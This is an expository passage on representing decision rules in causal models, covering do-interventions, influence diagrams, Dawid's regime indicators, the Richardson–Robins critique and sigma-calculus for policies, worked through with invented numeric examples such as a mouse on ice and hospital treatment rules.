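# Representing decision rules in causal models with regime indicators and mechanism variables

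## Why an ordinary causal graph leaves out the decision rule

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes represent variables and whose arrows represent direct causal influence. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system, say by giving a drug or raising a tax. Many of these systems contain a decision-maker, such as a person, a firm, an animal or software trained to score well at a task. It chooses by a rule that can change when the decision-maker's surroundings change. An ordinary causal graph shows what an action causes, but not what the rule behind the action depends on. Regime indicators and mechanism variables, which build on ideas from statistics and game theory, are extra nodes that add the missing information.

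### Causal graphs and interventions

A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. The survey *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a job-training example with three random variables: L is a person's motivation, A is whether the person joins the programme, and Y is whether the person finds work. Motivated people are more likely to join and also more likely to find work whether or not they join, so the graph has the arrows L → A and L → Y. It also has the arrow A → Y, which represents any effect of the programme on finding work. This is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that all its edges are arrows and following them never leads back to the starting node. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows.

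Each variable comes with a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete outcome:

P(l, a, y) = P(l) × P(a | l) × P(y | l, a)

An invented example shows why the graph is useful. Suppose half the people in a town are motivated. Motivated people join the programme with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. A motivated person finds work with probability 0.8 after the programme and 0.6 without it, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 for the others. The programme therefore raises everyone's probability of finding work by 0.2. Yet 72% of those who join find work, against 28% of those who don't, a gap more than twice the true effect. The gap is this large because most of the people who joined were already motivated.

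An intervention sets a variable from outside. The usual notation is do(A = a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute its effect, one strikes out the factor for A, puts in the chosen value, and leaves the other factors alone:

P(l, y | do(A = a)) = P(l) × P(y | l, a)

The arrows into A disappear from the graph. In the town, putting everybody through the programme gives 60% employment and keeping everybody out gives 40%, which recovers the true difference of 20 percentage points.

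This is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable's value. A soft intervention replaces the rule for how the variable responds to its parents. For example, the organisers might allocate places by lottery or reserve most of them for unmotivated people. In either case, A still varies from person to person, but it follows a new distribution. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also let a soft intervention change the set of parents, and they treat a hard intervention as the special case in which the new distribution gives one value probability 1.

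The same system can also take the form of equations:

L = f_L(ε_L), A = f_A(L, ε_A), Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

The ε terms are noise and represent everything the model leaves out. They are the only source of randomness, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable. A structural causal model is a set of such structural equations with a distribution for the noise. A hard intervention on A replaces f_A with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with a different function.

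Either way, the method assumes that changing one equation leaves the others as they were. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy, and they warn that it can fail. A treatment may change how patients behave or how they report their symptoms, and then f_Y is no longer the function the modeller estimated. Decision-makers in general pose a similar problem, because they may also change their behaviour in response to an intervention.

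One more tool, d-separation, reads off a graph which variables carry information about which others. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of observed variables Z blocks the path in either of two ways:

- The path runs through a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →) whose middle node M is in Z.
- The path runs through a collider (→ M ←), and neither M nor any descendant of M is in Z.

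A set of variables Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If any path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

The lottery removes the arrow L → A and leaves A → Y ← L, with a collider at Y. Winning a place then carries no information about motivation. Looking only at people who found work means conditioning on Y, which opens the path between A and L. On the numbers above, 75% of the employed who lost the lottery are motivated, against 67% of the employed who won. Somebody who found work without the programme probably had some other advantage, such as motivation.

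The separations in a graph do not determine the direction of every arrow. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C have the same separations, but setting A from outside affects C only in the first. We can use a graph to reason about interventions only if we also assume that its arrows represent causal effects.

### Influence diagrams and games

In the job-training graph, the decision to join is one more random variable with a fixed distribution. An influence diagram instead separates chance nodes (circles), for variables set by nature, from decision nodes (squares), for variables set by an agent. It also has utility nodes (diamonds) for what the agent is trying to get. An arrow into a decision node is an information edge, which means the agent knows the value at its tail when choosing. If a variable has no such arrow, the agent must choose without knowing its value.

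Analysts first used these diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has optimised it for some objective. In this version, the arrows are causal and every chance and utility node has a structural function, but a decision node has none until an agent selects one.

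The use of influence diagrams for several agents goes back to *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001). In the paper's example, Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who lowers the chance that it dies over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but unable to observe the tree's health directly. The diagram has an information edge to Bob's decision from the tree's sickness, but not from the poisoning.

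A decision rule is a probability distribution over the actions at one decision, given what the agent observes there. "Call the doctor with probability 0.9 if the tree looks sick, and otherwise never" is a decision rule for Bob. A policy is all of one agent's decision rules, so Alice's policy has two parts, and a policy profile is the policies of all the agents together. (Koller and Milch write "strategy" for policy.)

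A decision rule has exactly the same form as the conditional distribution of a chance node, as Koller and Milch point out. Plug a rule into every decision, and the influence diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic graph. With π for the policy profile and π_D for the rule at decision D, the probability of a complete outcome v is

P^π(v) = [product over chance and utility nodes V of P(v_V | parents of V)] × [product over decisions D of π_D(d | parents of D)]

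An agent's expected utility under π is its average utility under this distribution, summed over its utility nodes if it has several. A policy is a best response to the other agents' policies if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected utility against those policies. If Bob reliably calls the doctor at the first yellow leaf, poisoning is less likely to clear the view, and Alice's best response may be to leave the tree alone. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

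Hammond and colleagues call a many-agent diagram a causal game when all its arrows are causal. In the older diagrams, arrows between chance nodes need not be causal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal games in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* to study when a group of agents behaves like a single agent. They define utility as a function of the other variables instead of giving it a node, because separate utility nodes can be linked by logic with no causal process between them. This would happen if one agent wanted the number of bicycles in the world to be high and another wanted it to be low. The problem does not arise with one agent and one goal.

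### A mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the problem. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its final position is X. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

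A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. For general p and q, going right gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1) more than going left, which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so its decision rule is a single number r, the probability of going right. Its expected utility is 0.30 + 0.40r, so the best rule is r = 1.

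Now somebody changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The expected utilities trade places:

| Decision rule | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always go left | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that keeps its old rule drops to 0.30. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides stays at 0.70, and one that goes each way half the time gets 0.50. The graph is D → X → U for all three mice, both before and after the change.

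The standard methods each produce an answer by assuming whether the mouse adapts to the change in q. If we treat the graph as an ordinary causal model, the change is a soft intervention on U, which replaces the distribution of U given X with a new one. By autonomy, everything else stays the same, including the distribution of D, and the answer is 0.30. This is correct for a mouse that does not adapt. If we treat the graph as an influence diagram and solve it again with the new q, the answer is 0.70, which is correct for a mouse that knows the new odds and acts on them. The diagram does not specify which calculation to use. Hammond and colleagues attribute this gap to the way game theory usually presents a game as an object to be solved and leaves the solving procedure out of the representation. The agents' policies may depend on the game's parameters and on one another, but the diagram has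 no place to record these dependencies.

Adding an arrow among the existing nodes does not help. An arrow from U to D would create a cycle, and it would also be false, because on any one run the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese. Adding a node for the cheese's location, with an information edge to D, would describe a mouse that can see the cheese. That mouse heads for the right square every time, fails only when it slips, and gets 0.75 whatever q is. The mouse that gets 0.70 cannot see the cheese before it chooses. It knows the odds, perhaps from many earlier runs, and has settled on a rule that suits them. The rule changed in response to q, but neither q nor the rule is a node in the graph.

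The two kinds of mouse have counterparts among real systems. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat keeps switching it as before, and the room gets colder. If the designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The same is true of software trained by reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A finished program with its learning switched off keeps its policy when the world changes, but retraining in the changed world would produce a different policy. Economists know a similar problem as the Lucas critique. A government that sees a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment in past data and tries to exploit it may find that firms and workers have changed their decision rules in response to the new policy, and that the trade-off has disappeared.

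To get the right number for the mouse, a modeller therefore needs to know whether the decision rule for D responds to q, which D → X → U cannot show. Mechanism variables add both the rule and q to the graph as nodes. The graph then has an arrow from q to the rule only if the mouse adapts.

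## Marking who sets a variable with a regime indicator

The simplest of these extra nodes is the regime indicator. Its value shows only whether a variable arose naturally or somebody set it from outside, and it does not contain a decision rule. The statistician Philip Dawid built an approach to causal inference around this node. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, distinguishes the value of a variable X from the state of its indicator F_X, which describes how X came to take that value.

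### Adding the node to a graph

For a variable X that someone could set, the modeller adds a node F_X to the graph, with an arrow from F_X to X and no arrows into F_X. F_X can take any value that X can take, plus "idle" (written ∅). When F_X is idle, X depends on its other parents in the usual way. When F_X = x, someone sets X to x, and X's other parents have no effect on it. Dawid calls the result an augmented graph.

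Here is an invented example. Half the patients with some illness have a mild form (U = 1) and half have a severe form (U = 0). U is a background variable here, not a utility. The drug for the illness has unpleasant side effects, so doctors prescribe it (X = 1) to 80% of the mild cases but only 20% of the severe ones. The probability of recovery (Y = 1) is

P(Y = 1 | X, U) = 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5U

The drug therefore adds 0.1 to anybody's chance of recovery, and having the mild form adds 0.5. The augmented graph has the arrows U → X, U → Y, X → Y and F_X → X. The probability of a complete outcome is

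P(u, x, y | F_X) = P(u) × P(x | u, F_X) × P(y | x, u)

Only the middle factor depends on the indicator:

| F_X | Mild cases on the drug | Severe cases on the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 55% | no such patients |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | no such patients | 45% |

In the idle regime, 80% of the patients on the drug are mild cases, so their recovery rate is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. If a health authority gives the drug to everybody, only half the patients on it are mild cases, and the rate is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Someone who compared treated and untreated patients in the hospital records would conclude that the drug raises recovery by 40 percentage points, when the true figure is 10.

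F_X is a parameter, not a random variable. The formula gives one distribution for each value of F_X. It gives no probability that the regime is idle, and none is needed. The distribution for F_X = 1 is the one Pearl writes with do(X = 1).

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, uses almost the same node to prove a rule about when observing Z = z and setting Z to z have the same consequences for Y. The proof adds a node F_Z with an arrow to Z. If Y is independent of F_Z given Z, then once the value of Z is known, learning how Z got that value gives no further information about Y. F_Z stands for the function that determines Z, so it is close to a mechanism variable. Pearl took the device from his own earlier paper, which treats interventions as variables in a larger probability space. Dawid treats them as parameters, but the answers agree because the calculation always takes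 the indicator's value as given.

### Independence from something that is not random

Ordinary independence relates random variables, and F_X is not one, so a statement such as "Y is independent of F_X" needs a definition. Statisticians have long used the idea without defining it. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, give the example of several counts from a Poisson distribution (a standard model for how often an event occurs) with an unknown mean. Once we know the total, the distribution of the individual counts is the same whatever the mean is. In this sense the counts are independent of the mean given the total, even though the mean is a fixed number.

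Extended conditional independence makes this precise. A is independent of B given C if the distribution of A, given B and C, depends only on C. A must consist of random variables, but B and C may include parameters. Every parameter must appear in B or C, since A has no definite distribution until the parameters have values. Constantinou and Dawid prove that the usual rules for combining independence statements still apply under some technical conditions, for example when all random variables are discrete. A modeller can use d-separation on an augmented graph just as on an ordinary one.

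Three statements matter most in the drug example:

- **U is independent of F_X.** This holds. One path between them has a collider at X (F_X → X ← U) and the other has a collider at Y (F_X → X → Y ← U), so both are blocked. Imposing a treatment does not change how many patients have the mild form.
- **Y is independent of F_X given X.** This is the condition of no confounding, and it fails here. Conditioning on X blocks the path F_X → X → Y, but it opens F_X → X ← U → Y, where X is a collider. The recovery rate with the drug is 0.70 in the idle regime and 0.55 when the authority imposes it.
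- **Y is independent of F_X given X and U.** This holds, because conditioning on U closes the path that X opened. With the drug, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, whoever decided that they should have it.

When F_X = 0, nobody takes the drug, so that regime has no recovery rate for people who do. Dawid allows the modeller to assign any value to such undefined rates. The second statement therefore compares the idle regime only with F_X = 1 for patients on the drug, and only with F_X = 0 for patients off it.

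The first and third statements are enough to get from hospital records to the effect of an intervention:

P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_u P(u | F_X = x) × P(y | x, u, F_X = x)

= Σ_u P(u | idle) × P(y | x, u, idle)

The first statement lets us replace the first factor, and the third statement lets us replace the second factor. Every term in the last line comes from the idle regime, and for x = 1 the line equals 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls a variable with these properties a sufficient covariate. The method works only if the records include U, the severity of each case. Without U, we can't calculate the 0.55 from the 0.70 in the records.

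Regime indicators also help distinguish graphs with the same separations, such as A → B → C and A ← B → C. Adding F_A to the first gives F_A → A → B → C, where the path from F_A to C is open. Adding it to the second gives F_A → A ← B → C, where the collider at A blocks the path. The arrow between B and C in the second graph can still be reversed, because F_A → A ← B ← C has the same separations. Dawid therefore locates the causal content of an augmented graph in its independence statements rather than in its individual arrows.

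Pearl's usual reading of a causal graph allows an intervention on every variable, which amounts to giving every variable an indicator, so no arrow is reversible. The published version of the foundations article, Dawid (2021), instead recommends indicators only for variables on which an intervention would be meaningful.

### What Dawid leaves out, and what it costs

The main alternatives to this notation are potential outcomes and structural equations. In the potential outcomes approach, each patient has two outcomes from the start, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the treatment determines which one we observe. Dawid objects that a decision-maker doesn't need this pair. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs to know how long the headache is likely to last with aspirin and how long without. Those are two distributions for a single variable Y, one for each setting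 of F_X. How Y(1) and Y(0) are related in the same person doesn't affect the choice, and no experiment can reveal it, because nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it.

Dawid has a similar complaint about the noise terms in structural equations. Many different combinations of functions and noise produce the same distributions in every regime, so we can't distinguish them with any data. They also imply the same effects for every intervention, so a modeller who only wants to know those effects can leave out the noise terms.

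In a comment printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, Dawid said he strongly preferred graphs with added intervention nodes. Pearl agreed that they had several advantages but kept the equations for two reasons. He found them a more natural way to think about how data arise, and they help with questions about the causes of a particular event. Dawid accepts that regime indicators are not enough for those questions.

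An augmented graph doesn't show whether a patient who took the drug in a randomised trial and recovered would have recovered without it. Suppose the trial shows that 55% of patients recover with the drug and 45% without. At least two explanations fit these results, and the augmented graph is the same for both. In the first, 45% of patients would recover either way, 10% would recover only with the drug, and 45% wouldn't recover in either case. The drug then never does harm, and it made the difference for 10 of every 55 patients who took it and recovered, or 18%. In the second, 55% of patients would recover only with the drug and the other 45% only without it, so the drug made the difference for every patient who took it and recovered.

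A structural causal model gives a single answer only because the modeller has chosen one of the stories. Dawid points out that the data support only a range, which extra measurements can sometimes narrow. In this example, recording whether each patient had the mild form lowers the upper limit from 100% to 55%. The answer matters in court, where a claimant may have to show that a company's drug caused one person's illness, but a health authority doesn't need it to decide whether to offer the drug.

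### Richardson and Robins's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from Richardson and Robins (2023), two statisticians who work with potential outcomes. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, they welcome Dawid's project but find that X, Y and F_X are not enough to define a causal model. Their example is a company that sells dietary supplements. It finds that its customers have lower cholesterol than other people, though the comparison is confounded. It then hires a testing firm to run a randomised trial and makes clear that repeat business depends on getting the same result. The firm alters the measuring software until the two studies agree. Y is now independent of F_X given X, as it would be after an honest trial of an unconfounded treatment.

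The remedy is another variable, X*, for the treatment a person would have received if nobody had intervened. Dawid's foundations article already includes it. When F_X is idle, X equals X*, and otherwise X equals F_X. The absence of confounding then follows from a stronger condition called ignorability, under which X* carries no information about the outcome once someone has set the treatment. The drug example violates ignorability because, when the authority gives everybody the drug, 70% of the patients whose doctors would have prescribed it anyway recover, compared with 40% of the others. The 70% matches the figure in the idle regime because these are the same kinds of patients on the same drug, a match Dawid calls distributional consistency. Ignorability is hard to check in practice because ordinary records contain only people who got the treatment chosen for them. Dawid therefore wants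 an argument for it from outside the data, such as the use of a lottery to assign treatments.

A second objection concerns graphs with several regime indicators. Dawid proves that, given X, if Y does not depend on F_1 when F_2 is fixed, and does not depend on F_2 when F_1 is fixed, then Y does not depend on F_1 and F_2 jointly. The proof assumes that F_1 and F_2 are independent. Neither is random, so this "fictitious" independence has no probabilistic meaning, but Dawid treats it as a harmless device within the proof.

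Richardson and Robins show that the step can fail for parameters in general. Let a and b each take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, but require them to have the same sign. Let Y have one distribution when both are negative and another when both are positive. If b is fixed at −1, a can only be −2 or −1, and Y's distribution is the same for both. Likewise, changing either parameter while holding the other at any fixed value never changes Y's distribution. Yet the distribution differs between (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and no sequence of allowed single-parameter changes leads from the first pair to the second.

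The objection exposes a gap in Dawid's proof, but his conclusions still hold because regime indicators have a special structure. In most causal models, the modeller can combine their values freely. Richardson and Robins show that a weaker condition is enough. From any allowed combination with active indicators, the modeller must be able to return at least one of them to idle and reach another allowed combination. Repeating this step connects every regime to the one in which all indicators are idle, and Y's distribution stays the same at each step. The condition can hold even when early choices limit later ones. If the second stage of a treatment is removing the stitches from a particular operation, nobody can impose that stage without the operation, but one can still impose the operation and leave the second stage's indicator idle. Dawid's 2020 draft had noted that one could read the fictitious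 independence as saying that neither indicator restricts the values of the other.

Richardson and Robins also propose a simpler version of the theory. Dawid uses X* to justify the augmented graph and then removes it, keeping X. They keep X* and remove X, which is an exact function of X* and F_X. Including such variables in a graph can make d-separation miss some independences. Their version first assumes consistency, meaning that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. It then needs one independence condition per variable, so a graph with five variables, two of which someone can set, needs five conditions instead of the nine in Dawid's scheme. The result has the same form as their single-world intervention graphs, which split each variable that someone sets into its natural value and its imposed value. For questions about interventions, the choice between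 Dawid's notation and potential outcomes is therefore largely a matter of convenience.

### When a regime indicator is enough

This notation suits questions about what would happen if someone set a variable, when the variable's natural behaviour is not the focus. It adds one node for each such variable and makes the assumptions visible in the graph. For instance, leaving out an arrow from F_X to Y means assuming that the intervention affects Y only through X. The testing firm's altered software would break that assumption, and so would a trial in which patients felt better just because someone paid attention to them. With additional values for F_X, the same node can represent policies that depend on observations, such as giving the drug only to mild cases.

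A regime indicator is not enough to model the mouse on the ice. An indicator F_D on the mouse's choice gives the correct answer when an experimenter makes the mouse go right, whether or not the mouse adapts its decision rule to q. When F_D is idle, the mouse chooses for itself, and the effect of changing q depends on whether its rule adapts, but the idle setting doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mouse.

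## Computing the effect of a policy from data

After representing a policy with a regime indicator, the modeller still has to work out what the policy would achieve. A hospital considering a rule such as "give the drug only to patients in severe pain" usually has to predict the results before anyone has tried it, using data from when doctors followed a different rule.

### Rules that depend on an observation

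Pearl's book *Causality* gives a formula for the simplest case. Suppose a rule g sets X to g(z) whenever an observed variable Z has the value z. Splitting the population by Z gives

P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(X = g(Z)), z) × P(z | do(X = g(Z)))

Both factors simplify if X has no effect on Z. Changing how X comes about then leaves the distribution of Z alone, so the last factor is just P(z). And among people with Z = z, the rule sets X to the single value g(z), exactly as a hard intervention would. Therefore

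P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z [P(y | do(x), z) at x = g(z)] × P(z)

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y among people with Z = z when someone sets X to x.

Here is an invented example. A hospital asks patients about their pain when they arrive, and 40% report severe pain (Z = 1). It can then give them a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). The probability that a patient recovers within a month (Y = 1) is as follows:

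| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pain (60% of patients) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Severe pain (40% of patients) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The overall recovery rate depends on who gets the drug:

- Nobody: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38
- Everybody: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46
- Only patients with severe pain: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58

A stochastic policy gives a probability P*(x | z) for each treatment instead of a fixed choice, and the formula then averages over x as well:

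P(y; P*) = Σ_z Σ_x P(y | do(x), z) × P*(x | z) × P(z)

If the hospital flips a coin for each patient, 42% recover. If it issues a guideline that doctors follow imperfectly, so that 90% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones get the drug, 53.6% recover. A stochastic policy's result is always a weighted average of the results of deterministic rules, so randomising cannot raise the recovery rate above 58% here.

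The overall recovery rates, 0.38 without the drug and 0.46 with it, are not enough to work out the 0.58. If pain made no difference, every patient would have a 0.38 chance of recovery without the drug and a 0.46 chance with it. The overall rates would be the same, but treating only the severe cases would give 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.412, which is worse than treating everybody. Other tables with the same overall rates put the result anywhere from 0 to 0.78. The overall rates determine only the sum of the recovery rates from treating just the severe cases and treating just the mild ones. That sum is 0.38 + 0.46 = 0.84, because the two rules together use each cell of the table once. Finding each rate separately requires the trial's results by level of pain.

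### Getting the conditional effects from records

Often the only data are records of what doctors chose to do, rather than results from a trial. Pearl calls a causal effect identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it. One can show that an effect is not identifiable by constructing two models that fit the graph and produce the same observed distribution but differ in that effect.

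The best-known sufficient condition is the back-door criterion. A set of observed variables satisfies it if none of them is a descendant of X and together they block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. If the hospital's doctors had decided based on reported pain alone, the graph would have the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Z would then satisfy the criterion, and P(y | do(x), z) would equal P(y | x, z), so we could compute all four numbers in the table directly from the records.

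If the doctors had also taken the patient's age (W) into account, and age affects recovery, the analyst would need to average over it:

P(y | do(x), z) = Σ_w P(y | x, z, w) × P(w | z)

The new rule need not mention age at all. Age matters here because it influenced the old decisions.

### Sigma-calculus

Larger graphs require a more systematic method. For hard interventions, Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression until it contains only quantities that can be computed from the data. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) extends it to policies with the sigma-calculus, whose regime indicator σ_X plays the same role as F_X. When σ_X is not idle, a new function replaces the one that normally determines X. The new function can be a constant, a deterministic function of observed variables, or a random choice with stated probabilities given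 those variables.

The new function may have different inputs from the old one. In one of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, students currently get tutoring if they are motivated enough to ask for it. The school is considering making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and offering it to nobody else. The original graph has an arrow from motivation to tutoring, and the graph under the policy replaces it with an arrow from previous grades. A hard intervention only removes arrows, but a policy can add them, so the modeller may have to check the graphs for both regimes.

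In the three rules below, σ_X and σ′_X are any two regimes for X, and W is whatever else we condition on. Each letter can stand for a set of variables. Other variables may have their own policies, provided these are the same on both sides of each equation.

- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation T. P(y | w, t; σ_X) = P(y | w; σ_X) if W d-separates Y from T in the graph under σ_X.
- Rule 2 changes the regime when we observe X. P(y | x, w; σ_X) = P(y | x, w; σ′_X) if W d-separates Y from X in the graphs for both regimes, after we delete all arrows out of X.
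- Rule 3 changes the regime when we do not observe X. P(y | w; σ_X) = P(y | w; σ′_X) if W d-separates Y from X in the graphs for both regimes, after we delete the arrows into every member of X that is not an ancestor of W.

Take the hospital whose doctors went by reported pain alone, and let σ_X be the policy of treating only severe cases. Pain determines treatment in both regimes, so both have the graph Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y. To apply Rule 2, delete the arrow X → Y. The only path left between X and Y is X ← Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. Therefore

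P(y | x, z; σ_X) = P(y | x, z)

Rule 3 gives P(z; σ_X) = P(z), because with the arrow Z → X deleted, the only path between Z and X has a collider at Y. The policy specifies P(x | z; σ_X). Multiplying the three factors and summing over x and z gives the stochastic formula, with P(y | x, z) from the records in place of P(y | do(x), z).

Rule 2 requires X to be among the variables we condition on. Conditioning on X changes nothing after do(x), because everybody has X = x, but under a policy it selects the group with a particular value of X. For example, if the hospital treats only severe cases, 70% of the patients on the drug recover, compared with 58% of all patients under this policy and the 46% who would recover if everybody took the drug.

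A policy can also create confounding. Under the old system, previous grades do not affect who gets tutoring among equally motivated students. Once the school allocates tutoring by grades, comparing tutored and untutored students with the same motivation means comparing weak students with strong ones. To carry over results from the old records, an analyst must therefore condition on previous grades as well as motivation.

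### What the rules can derive

The 2020 paper proves that sigma-calculus is sound, meaning that its rules never lead to a wrong formula. Later that year, Correa and Bareinboim's *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* proved that the calculus is also complete for a broad class of problems. For these problems, if the graph and the data determine the effect of a policy, the three rules and ordinary probability theory are enough to derive a formula for it.

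The result covers data from several populations, including data from experiments that followed a policy. In the paper's opening example, a hospital wants to predict survival under a new protocol for two successive treatments. A secondary condition may appear between the treatments. Hospital A has run a suitable study, but its patients survive at different rates from those at the hospital making the prediction. Hospital B has run another, but the secondary condition occurs at a different rate there. Neither study is enough alone, so the formula combines the frequency of the secondary condition from Hospital A, survival given the treatments from Hospital B, and the treatment probabilities from the new protocol.

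The same paper proves that a policy's effect on Y is identifiable if and only if the joint distribution of Y and its ancestors, excluding X, is identifiable under a hard intervention on X. The ancestors are those in the graph under the policy. For the drug, this joint distribution is P(y, z | do(x)). The overall rates of 0.38 and 0.46 come from P(y | do(x)), which doesn't include the relationship between recovery and pain.

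Completeness also depends on the form of the data. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, consider the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is unobserved. Separate datasets give the joint distributions of X and Z, of X and T, and of Z and W, but no dataset contains both W and T. The three distributions determine the joint distribution of W and T, but do-calculus cannot derive it. Do-calculus derivations use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and no single formula built from these operations works in every model. In the family of models used for the proof, the natural formula divides by the strength of the association between X and Z, so it is undefined when X and Z are independent, even though W and T are then simply independent too. Sigma-calculus derivations use the same four operations, so they cannot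 derive the joint distribution of W and T either.

### Several decisions in a row

Doctors often treat a patient, see what happens, and then decide what to do next. Dawid and Constantinou (2013), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, write such a process as a sequence L_1, A_1, L_2, A_2, …, Y, where each L is what the doctor observes and each A is an action. A strategy specifies each action, or a probability for each action, given everything recorded so far. With two actions, the probability of a complete history under a strategy is

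P(l_1) × P*(a_1 | l_1) × P(l_2 | l_1, a_1) × P*(a_2 | l_1, a_1, l_2) × P(y | l_1, a_1, l_2, a_2)

The strategy gives the factors marked with a star, and the other three have to come from data. The first action usually affects what the doctor sees before the second, so the distribution of L_2 depends on A_1. In the single-decision formula, by contrast, X could not affect Z.

The easiest way to compute the final result is to work backwards, a method introduced by James Robins. Suppose every patient starts on the same drug, and after a month 60% have improved. Those who have improved recover with probability 0.8 if they stay on the drug and 0.6 if they switch to another. The rest recover with probability 0.3 if they stay and 0.5 if they switch. Under the strategy "stay if you have improved, otherwise switch", the recovery rate is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, so the overall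 rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Keeping everybody on the drug gives 0.60, and switching everybody gives 0.56.

To take these probabilities from ordinary records, the analyst needs a condition called sequential ignorability. At every stage, given the recorded observations and actions so far, the next observation must have the same distribution in the records as it would under the strategy. In terms of regime indicators, each L (including the outcome Y) is independent of the regime given the recorded history. The condition fails if doctors acted on something relevant that they did not write down. For example, if they mostly switched the unimproved patients who looked strongest, 60% of the switched patients in the records might have recovered, when switching all the unimproved patients would lead to only 50% recovering.

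Dawid and Constantinou start from the weaker assumption that the condition would hold if the records included certain unobserved variables. They then look for circumstances in which it still holds without those variables. In one, the unobserved variables affect the doctors' actions only as random noise would, as in a trial that randomises patients again at each stage. In another, the unobserved variables do not influence later observations. The second case generally needs extra assumptions about which histories have positive probability, but Dawid and Constantinou prove that these are unnecessary when all the variables are discrete.

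Even when sequential ignorability fails, the graph may make a strategy's effect identifiable. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian, 2008) shows how to find a formula for the effect using the algorithms for hard interventions. But an effect that is identifiable for fixed actions may not be identifiable for a strategy. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl and Robins, 1995) gives an example with two treatments, X_1 and X_2, and an observation Z. If the plan fixes both treatments in advance, observational data identify its effect on Y. If X_2 instead depends on X_1 and Z, the data do not identify the effect, although researchers had believed they did. The technical report on sigma-calculus (2019) proves this by constructing two models that have the same observational distribution but give different effects for the plan. The new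 arrow from Z to X_2 invalidates the original derivation. As in the pain example, computing the plan's effect requires the joint distribution of Y and Z under fixed treatments, which the data here do not identify.

### What every calculation holds fixed

All these methods rely on autonomy, the assumption that every mechanism stays the same except the rules that the policy replaces. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, point out that a drug might work differently on people who had to take it against their religious objections. In the hospital, the figure of 0.58 depends on patients continuing to report their pain as before. If a third of those with mild pain claimed it was severe in order to get the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.54.

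The modeller has to supply the new policy as an input to the calculation. For the mouse on the ice, the stochastic formula gives the expected utility of any decision rule at any q, but it does not give the rule that the mouse will adopt after q changes.

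## Adding a mechanism variable for every variable

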